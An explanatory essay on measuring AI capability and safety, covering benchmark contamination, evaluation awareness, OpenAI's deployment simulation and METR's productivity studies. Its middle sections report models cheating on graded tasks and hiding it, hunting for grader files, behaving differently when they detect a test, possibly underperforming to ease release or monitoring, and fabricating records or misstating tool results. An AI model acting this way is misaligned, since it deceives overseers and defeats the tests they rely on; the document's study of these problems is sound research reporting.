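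Independent work supports using human time to measure task difficulty. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and others that estimated difficulty from AI successes and failures alone, and found it linearly related to the logarithm of human completion time. But human time also depends on who does the task. In METR's original March 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. A horizon of 4 hours in contractors' time could therefore correspond to between 13 and 48 minutes in maintainers' time.

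The same paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes, and used that trend as a forecast. Continuing the trend for 16 months gives roughly 4 hours in mid-2026. By METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours at about that time, though METR doesn't regard the figure as robust. Horizons grew, as forecast, but probably faster. Because the forecast covers only the same kind of task, it can't show how well a horizon predicts success on work with unclear goals or human reviewers.

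METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, and a system's success on nearly all the shorter ones tells us almost nothing about where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks would improve the estimate, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend several days on each. More one-hour tasks wouldn't help, for the same reason that a hundred items with a 99.5% success rate measure ability poorly.

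### Rating what a task demands

A benchmark score can't predict success on a new task unless someone can estimate the task's difficulty before any system attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating tasks on 18 general scales. The scales cover demands such as the level of reasoning or of knowledge in a field that a task requires, and one covers how hard the answer is to guess. A system's results on rated tasks show how much of each demand it can handle, and this profile predicts its success on other rated tasks.

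A profile measures several abilities separately instead of reducing them to one number, but it needs a rule for combining them. The paper gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Someone with poor eyesight can rely on the voice, so one ability compensates for the other. If a coding task requires both knowledge of tax law and fluency in an old programming language, neither ability can compensate for the other, and a formula that added the two would overestimate the performance of a system that had only one.

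Ge and colleagues measured the accuracy of a related method on coding agents. A language model graded each task on 15 features, including how much specialist knowledge the task required and how easily someone could verify the solution. A linear formula turned the grades into a predicted difficulty.

| What they predicted | Without task ratings | With task ratings | Using the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
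| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| A whole new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| A whole new benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how well the same kind of model does once agents have attempted the tasks. Ratings recovered about half of the possible improvement on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and less than half on a new benchmark. The new benchmark is closer to the case of a company with its own code.

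The company would also have less information for rating each request. The grader was given each task's reference solution and the tests that check it, and neither exists for a request that nobody has finished. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the grader was given only the problem statement. An AUC of 0.786 may be enough to sort a backlog into likely and unlikely successes. To estimate the average success rate over all the requests, the company would do better to run the agent on a random sample of them.

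### Reading ability from transcripts

When every leading model solves every item, their scores are equal but their transcripts still differ. One agent may find a bug in four steps, while another takes forty and recovers from several mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences reveal ability on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation using past results. For each half-year, they took the items that the three best earlier models had all solved and kept only the new models' correct transcripts on those items. A language model judge compared these in pairs with transcripts from earlier models of known ability. The researchers used the judgements to predict each new model's ability, then checked the prediction against an IRT estimate from the harder items, which the judge had not seen.

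Across 16 models and four fields, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model matched the average earlier one. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. An error of 0.5 turns a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 62% or 38%, which is accurate enough to rank models roughly but not to separate models of similar ability. The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in science and mathematics. Scoring each transcript without a comparison worked much less well.

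Hiding the reasoning text raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. This matters because outsiders usually can't see the reasoning of closed models. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the simple assumption for all six closed models the team tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method failed in early 2025, when developers introduced a new kind of model, the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Judges calibrated on earlier models underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error of 2.5 units, a task forecast to have a 50% chance of success would actually have a 92% chance. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only about halved the squared error, so the length of the new models' answers can't fully explain it. The method also did no better than the simple assumption in four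 of ten earlier periods in mathematics and science.

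## When the system recognises the test or was trained towards it

Developers may have trained a learned system on the test's own questions or on similar tasks, which raises its score. The system may also recognise the test while it is running and behave differently as a result. Reweighting and item response theory both assume that neither happens, as if the system were a solar panel, which can't memorise the laboratory lamp or distinguish it from the sun.

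### Why a score can rise faster than the ability

Contamination means that a model's training data included questions or answers from the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to this because its 500 problems come from public code repositories that also contain the fixes. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 problems had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions.

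Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the problems and solves the rest at its true rate s. Its score is

m + (1 − m) × s.

Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the test answers (m = 0.3) and can solve 60% of new problems of the same kind (s = 0.6). It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If the next version has memorised half of the answers and can solve 62% of new problems, it scores 81%, a gain of 9 points when its ability has risen by only 2.

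Flawed tests favour memorised answers. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A correct fix for one of these problems may fail because it differs from the published fix, while a copy of the published fix passes. *Apodex 1.1* lists a score of 92.2% for Claude Opus 5, or 461 of the 500 problems. Even if all 39 failures were among the 82 flawed problems, the model passed the other 43. It may have worked out the expected form from the rest of the code or remembered the published fix, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

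Changing to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily avoid flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Comparisons of two harnesses on that benchmark are probably less distorted than the absolute scores, because the same broken tasks count against the model in both harnesses.

A developer can also raise a score by training on many tasks of the same form as the test's problems, without using the problems themselves. Suppose this training raises an agent's success on short bug reports from 60% to 75% and on all other work from 60% to 63%. Its score on a benchmark of only short bug reports rises by 15 points. A company where such reports make up a fifth of the work gains 5.4 points (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3). The improvement is real, but much of it is confined to the kind of work in the benchmark.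 METR's maintainers saw something similar when newer models' patches began to pass the tests while the code remained too poor to merge.

New tasks can show roughly how much of a score comes from training towards the test. Suppose a model that predates a benchmark scores 50% on it and 46% on new tasks by the same designers, while a recent model scores 72% and 58%. The older model's drop suggests that the new tasks are about 4 points harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount, about 10 points of the recent model's 14-point drop come from contamination and training towards the test. The designers have to keep writing new tasks, since later models may be trained on these.

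Training on graded tasks can also teach a model to behave differently when it expects a grade. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded work. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in such ways by adding a prompt that said someone would grade it and making a grader clearly visible.

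### Three ways to measure recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the research group LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, uses 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, and the AUC measures how well these scores separate tests from real use.

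Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Developers have since released stronger models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which records more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

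Like other scores, these figures depend on the measurement conditions. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got an AUC of 0.83 in an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, against 0.76 in the newer one. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions. In the earlier benchmark, the model reached 0.95 on agent transcripts, while no model exceeded 0.77 on ordinary chats.

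Li and colleagues found two sources of bias in the earlier method. The first was its fixed set of questions, which suited some models better than others and lowered the measured AUC by up to 0.08. The second was the identity of the model that wrote the transcript. When six models each judged real conversations involving all six, the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have accounted for none. Every judge rated Claude's transcripts the most like real use. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own model did not remove the effect, so the team recommends using real conversations from the judge's own model family.

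Even an AUC near 0.9 allows many false alarms. Suppose a model identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is about what an AUC of 0.88 permits. If 1% of its conversations are tests, then out of 10,000 conversations it flags 80 tests and 1,980 real ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it suspected a test would mostly be doing so with real users. Needham's team found that models overestimate how often they are in a test.

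Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can tell a test from real use, but not whether it considers this unprompted. Researchers can look for unprompted awareness in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

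A lower rate of stated test awareness may mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most open models placed in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's Mythos model acting as though it had recognised a test while its written reasoning showed no sign of this. The rate of stated awareness is therefore a lower bound on how often a model recognises tests.

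A third method is to examine the model's activations. Researchers record them on prompts from tests and from real use, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the prompts, but that information may be trivial. For example, a probe trained on multiple-choice tests and casual chats may detect only the layout. Researchers can address this by including tests that look like chats and real requests that look like tests. To find out whether the model uses the information, they edit the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

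*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of measure on up to 37 open models. When asked whether a prompt was a test, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance, and the best reached an AUC of 0.71. Layout explained much of this. On prompts whose layout offered no clues, the best AUC was 0.62, and an instruction-trained Gemma 2 model fell from 0.68 to 0.51. After rewording had pushed two small Gemma models' own answers below chance, probes on those models still separated the prompts with an AUC above 0.98. Editing the activations also changed behaviour on three tasks, while random edits did not.

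Only one of the 15 correlations between the experiments was statistically significant. In that one, models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to changes in how a safety question was framed. People came to trust thermometers in the nineteenth century partly because instruments built on different principles agreed. Measures of evaluation awareness don't yet agree in this way, probably because they measure different things: what a model can tell when asked, what it mentions unprompted, what its activations contain, and what affects its actions. All of these models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the measures might agree better on the largest systems.

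### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use

A more direct approach is to compare what models do in a test with what they do in similar real situations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with six models. In the test, an agent working on a long task meets something that should make it pause, such as a warning, and succeeds by respecting it. The similar real decisions came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

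All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well when tested and badly elsewhere. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered more. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A model that expects one may mistake a genuine warning for the attacker's text and ignore it, believing that this is the right answer.

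Confusing cases could lead to both wrong guesses and failures, so this pattern doesn't prove that the guesses cause the failures. Hsu and Arnesen tested this with an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it, which shows that a belief about the objective can change behaviour. The null result is less informative about awareness itself, because the models had already noticed the test in most attempts, so being told often added no information.

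Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap either. If the success rates above hold for each model, a model that always guessed wrong would score 38.5 points below one that always guessed right, so wrong guesses alone could produce the largest gap only if the model guessed wrong in nearly every test attempt. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, but other differences between the test and real use probably contributed.

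OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that the matching between test cases and real cases is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the real warnings were plainer or easier to obey than those in the test, a model would succeed more often in real use even if it had no idea it was being tested. Outsiders also can't easily check the comparison, because it relies on private records of use. OpenAI does report that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A company could therefore use such a test to choose between models and still be badly wrong about how often any of them would ignore a warning.

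### A rule that nobody wrote

Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness made models do more covert harm and that adding it made them do less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

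The line in that experiment mentions behaviour as well as a benchmark, which hints at the objective. That hint may be why the line had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not, although the models and tasks also differed. The result comes from one task, and the author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, so its low rate of cheating in tasks designed as traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

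*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that a model's behaviour varies with what it thinks a test is for. The paper sorted the written reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B by whether the model thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it thought the test was about ability.

Some effects don't fit a simple division between tests and real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real, and 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. Both statements lowered compliance, although one suggests real use and the other a test. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. Only 21 of the 140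 effects were statistically significant, so most framings made no clear difference to most models.

When a language model behaves differently in tests, the direction of the error is harder to predict than it was with the Volkswagen software. Volkswagen had an obvious reason to make its cars cleaner in the test, so an investigator who suspected a trick knew which way the reading would be wrong. Nobody writes a rule that tells a language model how to respond to tests. Li and colleagues cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya in which, during training meant only to improve its skills, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how tasks are graded. A model's response may also change from one version to the next.

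The direction of the error is therefore unknown until someone measures it. OpenAI's six models respected warnings more often in use than in the test, which contradicts Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave. If that bound always held, people could treat a bad test result as a reason not to release a model, because they could expect its real behaviour to be no better.

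### What recognition could do to a capability score

Nearly all of this evidence concerns propensity, meaning whether models respect warnings, refuse harmful requests or cheat. A change in any of these doesn't show that a model's score in mathematics or programming would change too.

Recognising a test can lower a model's capability score only if the model also identifies roughly what the test measures, has some tendency to do worse on that kind of test, and can fail without the testers noticing. The testers' attempts at elicitation must also fail to bring the ability back.

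Some evidence suggests that models can meet the first condition. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose of an interaction 84% of the time when choosing from a list, and nearly half the time when answering in its own words. Anthropic treats the other conditions as possible. According to its 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to underperform.

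The tendency would not have to be strong. Let s be the success rate without any deliberate failure, r the share of tasks that the model recognises as a test, and d the share of those that it deliberately fails. Then

score = s × (1 − r × d).

A model that can do 60% of the tasks (s) and recognises 80% of them as tests (r) would score only 50% if it spoiled about 21% of the tasks it recognised (d). Those deliberate failures would be hard to pick out among the 40% of tasks that it fails anyway. If it spoiled none, it would score 60% however often it recognised the test. A high rate of evaluation awareness is therefore no evidence by itself that a capability score is too low.

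A small drop in a score is weak evidence that a model is hiding an ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that some results on OpenAI's biological tests were slightly lower than the previous model's, and mentions deliberate underperformance as a worry. Chance or a side effect of training could also cause such a drop. Before attributing it to a hidden ability, testers would need to find that the score recovers when they fine-tune the model on good demonstrations or remove the signs of a test.

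There is more direct evidence of errors in the other direction. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Hobbhahn describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. A model that expects a grader has a reason to look for one, so recognising the test can raise its score if the testers count a result obtained this way as success. Recognition is not the only cause of such errors, because a model can also exploit a badly designed task without thinking about tests.

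The company with the coding agent can mostly ignore deliberate underperformance, because there is little reason to expect an agent to hide its skill at fixing ordinary bugs. Cheating is a bigger concern, because an agent that looks for the grader in a benchmark won't find one in the company's repository, and its success rate there may be lower for that reason alone.

### Can a safe test match a dangerous situation?

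OpenAI points out that some failures are too serious to risk in real use. For example, nobody can give a model real control of a power station to find out whether it would misuse it. On this argument, tests for such failures must always differ from real use in at least one way, because they have to prevent the model from doing the harm. If the model can detect this and behaves differently as a result, the test gives the wrong result for the case that matters most.

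A test differs from the real case, but the difference may not appear in anything the model can see. A model that controls a simulated power station through a text interface receives only text, which could be identical to what it would receive from a real one. This is the argument for making tests more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists realism among the remedies, along with keeping information about evaluations out of training data and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

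Test environments are hard to keep realistic because more capable models notice more. OpenAI says that environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even in deployment simulation, which starts from real conversations, inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the test. Adding detail may not help either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A convincing company with authentic-looking emails doesn't help if nobody would give an assistant the task.

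Even a perfect copy of deployment conditions wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose models meet 1,000 simulated chances to seize a power station for every real one. A model that knew this could conclude from the opportunity alone that it was almost certainly in a test. But it would conclude the same in the real case, where the evidence looks identical. If it then acted the same way in both, the test would have predicted its behaviour correctly, even though the model was almost sure it was being tested.

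*A framework for eval awareness*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the aim of a test as eliciting the same behaviour as in deployment. Hiding the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In an example from the essay, a model designs a company's security and believes that the work is real, but it will be deployed in a different cybersecurity job. The test misleads because it represents the wrong job, even though the model does not suspect that it is being tested.

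Developers could also train a model to behave consistently by presenting the same task with and without signs of a test and rewarding the model for acting the same way in both cases. Recognising a test would then be harmless if this consistency carried over to situations outside training. But developers can only reward consistency between cases they can construct, and these don't include the dangerous real case. The cheating version of Claude gives some reason to doubt that consistency would carry over, because its behaviour on graded tasks was almost entirely separate from its behaviour elsewhere.

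A third reply is to measure the effect of recognition instead of awareness itself, so the different measures of awareness don't need to agree. A tester varies the signs of a test, or edits the activations that represent it, and records how much the behaviour changes. Hsu and Arnesen did this with statements about the objective. If the success rate stays between 58% and 62% under every variation, recognition probably matters little for that task. If it ranges from 20% to 60%, the tester should report the range and look for the cause.

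The method can miss an effect if the model is certain it is being tested whatever the prompt says, because the variations then change nothing. Editing activations may get around this, but only if the edit changes the relevant belief and leaves the rest of the model's reasoning intact. The results on supposed objectives suggest that awareness isn't a single quantity that an edit can reduce.

Testers can also search for bad behaviour without estimating how common it is. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such a discovery shows that a model can behave this way under some conditions, even if it recognised the test. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a failed attempt at elicitation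 is.

OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between its safety tests and real use. It can do this for warnings because they appear in ordinary programming sessions, where ignoring one is usually a mistake that people can repair. There are no records of a system having a real chance to take over a power station to compare with the test.

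## Estimating performance from real or simulated use

The company can avoid most of these problems by testing the coding agent on a random sample of the company's own requests. If its engineers accept 100 of 200 results, the success rate is 50%, give or take 7 points. The company doesn't have to correct for the harness, the mix of tasks or the scoring rule, because they are its own. The European Union took the same approach when it began collecting fuel-use data from devices in cars on the road.

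The drawback is that people have to use the system before anyone knows how well it works. That is acceptable for bug fixes that an engineer reviews anyway. A developer about to release a model to millions of people would rather have an estimate beforehand, and can try to get one by copying the conditions of use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI makes such a copy. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

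1. The team draws a random sample from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grading prompt for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
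5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as harassment, and dishonesty, such as claiming to work on a task in the background. The sample excludes business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of the model's use.

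OpenAI also tests new models on hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well the hard prompts and the simulation predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common, using nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

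The simulation did better than the hard prompts, but its lead is smaller than the headline figures imply. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so those prompts could not be used to predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

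Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one, and the simulation was no better than this overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse on the measure that the team had chosen in advance. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
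|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. On the chosen measure, this error hurt the simulation's score more than any other except the error for fabricated facts, and the two together outweighed its successes elsewhere.

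The simulation did best where behaviour changed most. Its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before a release, a developer can't know which categories will change and can only see where the forecast differs from the previous rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them.

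Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the real results, so those results could not influence the forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in the baselines that had made the simulation look better by comparison. After the corrections, the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts in forecasting rates was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047), but they no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

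### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after the release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate),

where A is the simulated rate on the old model's conversations, which is the forecast, and B is the simulated rate on the new model's conversations. The first ratio reflects the change in conversations and the second reflects the environment.

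Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, B is 10 and A is 8. The environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 3, and the change in conversations lowers it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.75. If A were 24 instead, two large errors would nearly cancel and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.25, so a forecast can look accurate even when the simulation is poor.

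For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people ask. The mix of conversations could still matter more in other cases, since these models were similar and a model with new abilities could attract new uses.

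An error that affects both models equally cancels when a developer compares them. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4, so the simulation underestimated both. The direction forecasts compare two simulated rates, which helps explain why they did better than the forecasts of the rates themselves.

The developer could therefore calibrate the simulation against the old model, whose real rate it knows. For harassment, this would raise the forecast from 36.5 to 36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6 = 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. The same correction would have improved the forecast for hate speech but worsened the one for sexual content, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110. The simulation's bias evidently changes between models in at least some categories.

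The replayed conversations looked like real use to a GPT-5.2 detector, which classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in ordinary test suites.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in return for free access. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. At that error, a real rate of 20 per 100,000 might be forecast as 8 or 49. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. An outside auditor could use WildChat to find large differences between companies' models, but not to check a precise claim. It may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others,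 because the conversations come from ChatGPT.

### From misbehaviour to success

All of these forecasts are about propensity. To forecast how often a model will succeed, a developer would need to simulate much longer stretches of work. A grader can recognise harassment in a single reply, but an agent may need hundreds of tool calls to finish a ticket, and each call's result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast.

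Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having a second model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and judged which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

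That is a good result for realism, but measuring capability also requires the simulator to be accurate. If it reports that a patch passed its tests when the real tests would have failed, the success rate will be wrong even if the transcript looks natural. Running the real tests on a copy of the code avoids this problem when the work doesn't depend on outside services.

A capability forecast also needs a standard of success. Old tickets have accepted solutions, but a different solution may be just as good, so someone has to review the agent's work. Even with that review, replaying a single reply leaves out the user's response. A user might correct a small misunderstanding at once, or not notice it until the agent has built on it for an hour. The team's early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the misbehaviour forecasts, but success on a long task probably depends on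 these exchanges more than misbehaviour does.

The company could run a small version itself. It would draw 200 old tickets at random, restore the code to the day each ticket arrived, and hide the later history so that the agent couldn't look up the fix. It would run the agent in its own harness and ask engineers to review the patches without knowing who wrote them. This would estimate the agent's success on last year's requests, including the database migrations that the public benchmark lacked.

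Records of actual work also show how well agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single average would mislead a team that does mostly one or the other. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, so the rise can't be credited to better models alone.

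### Experienced developers with and without AI

People usually work with an AI system rather than leaving it to work alone. Measuring their joint performance treats the person as part of the set-up, and a randomised experiment is the best way to isolate the system's contribution. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one that METR ran with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers first listed the tasks, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one.

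Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the experiment, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI sped programmers up. In one, programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server that had to pass a set of visible tests. The developers in METR's study worked on projects they had known for an average of five years, with over a million lines of code on average. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.

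High scores on coding benchmarks are compatible with this slowdown. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks in some of these projects, but it usually omitted documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that tests only the core would count this as a success, but the developer would still have to finish the work and might have been quicker without help.

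The result applies to early 2025, when the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

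Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI cuts 30 of a developer's 100 ten-hour tasks to two hours each and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 24%, but the measured saving falls to 14% if the developer withholds half of the 30 tasks, and to zero if the developer withholds all of them. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

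One remedy is to give everyone the same task. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No one had to work without AI, and no one could withhold a task. However, the experiment provides little evidence about other work, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

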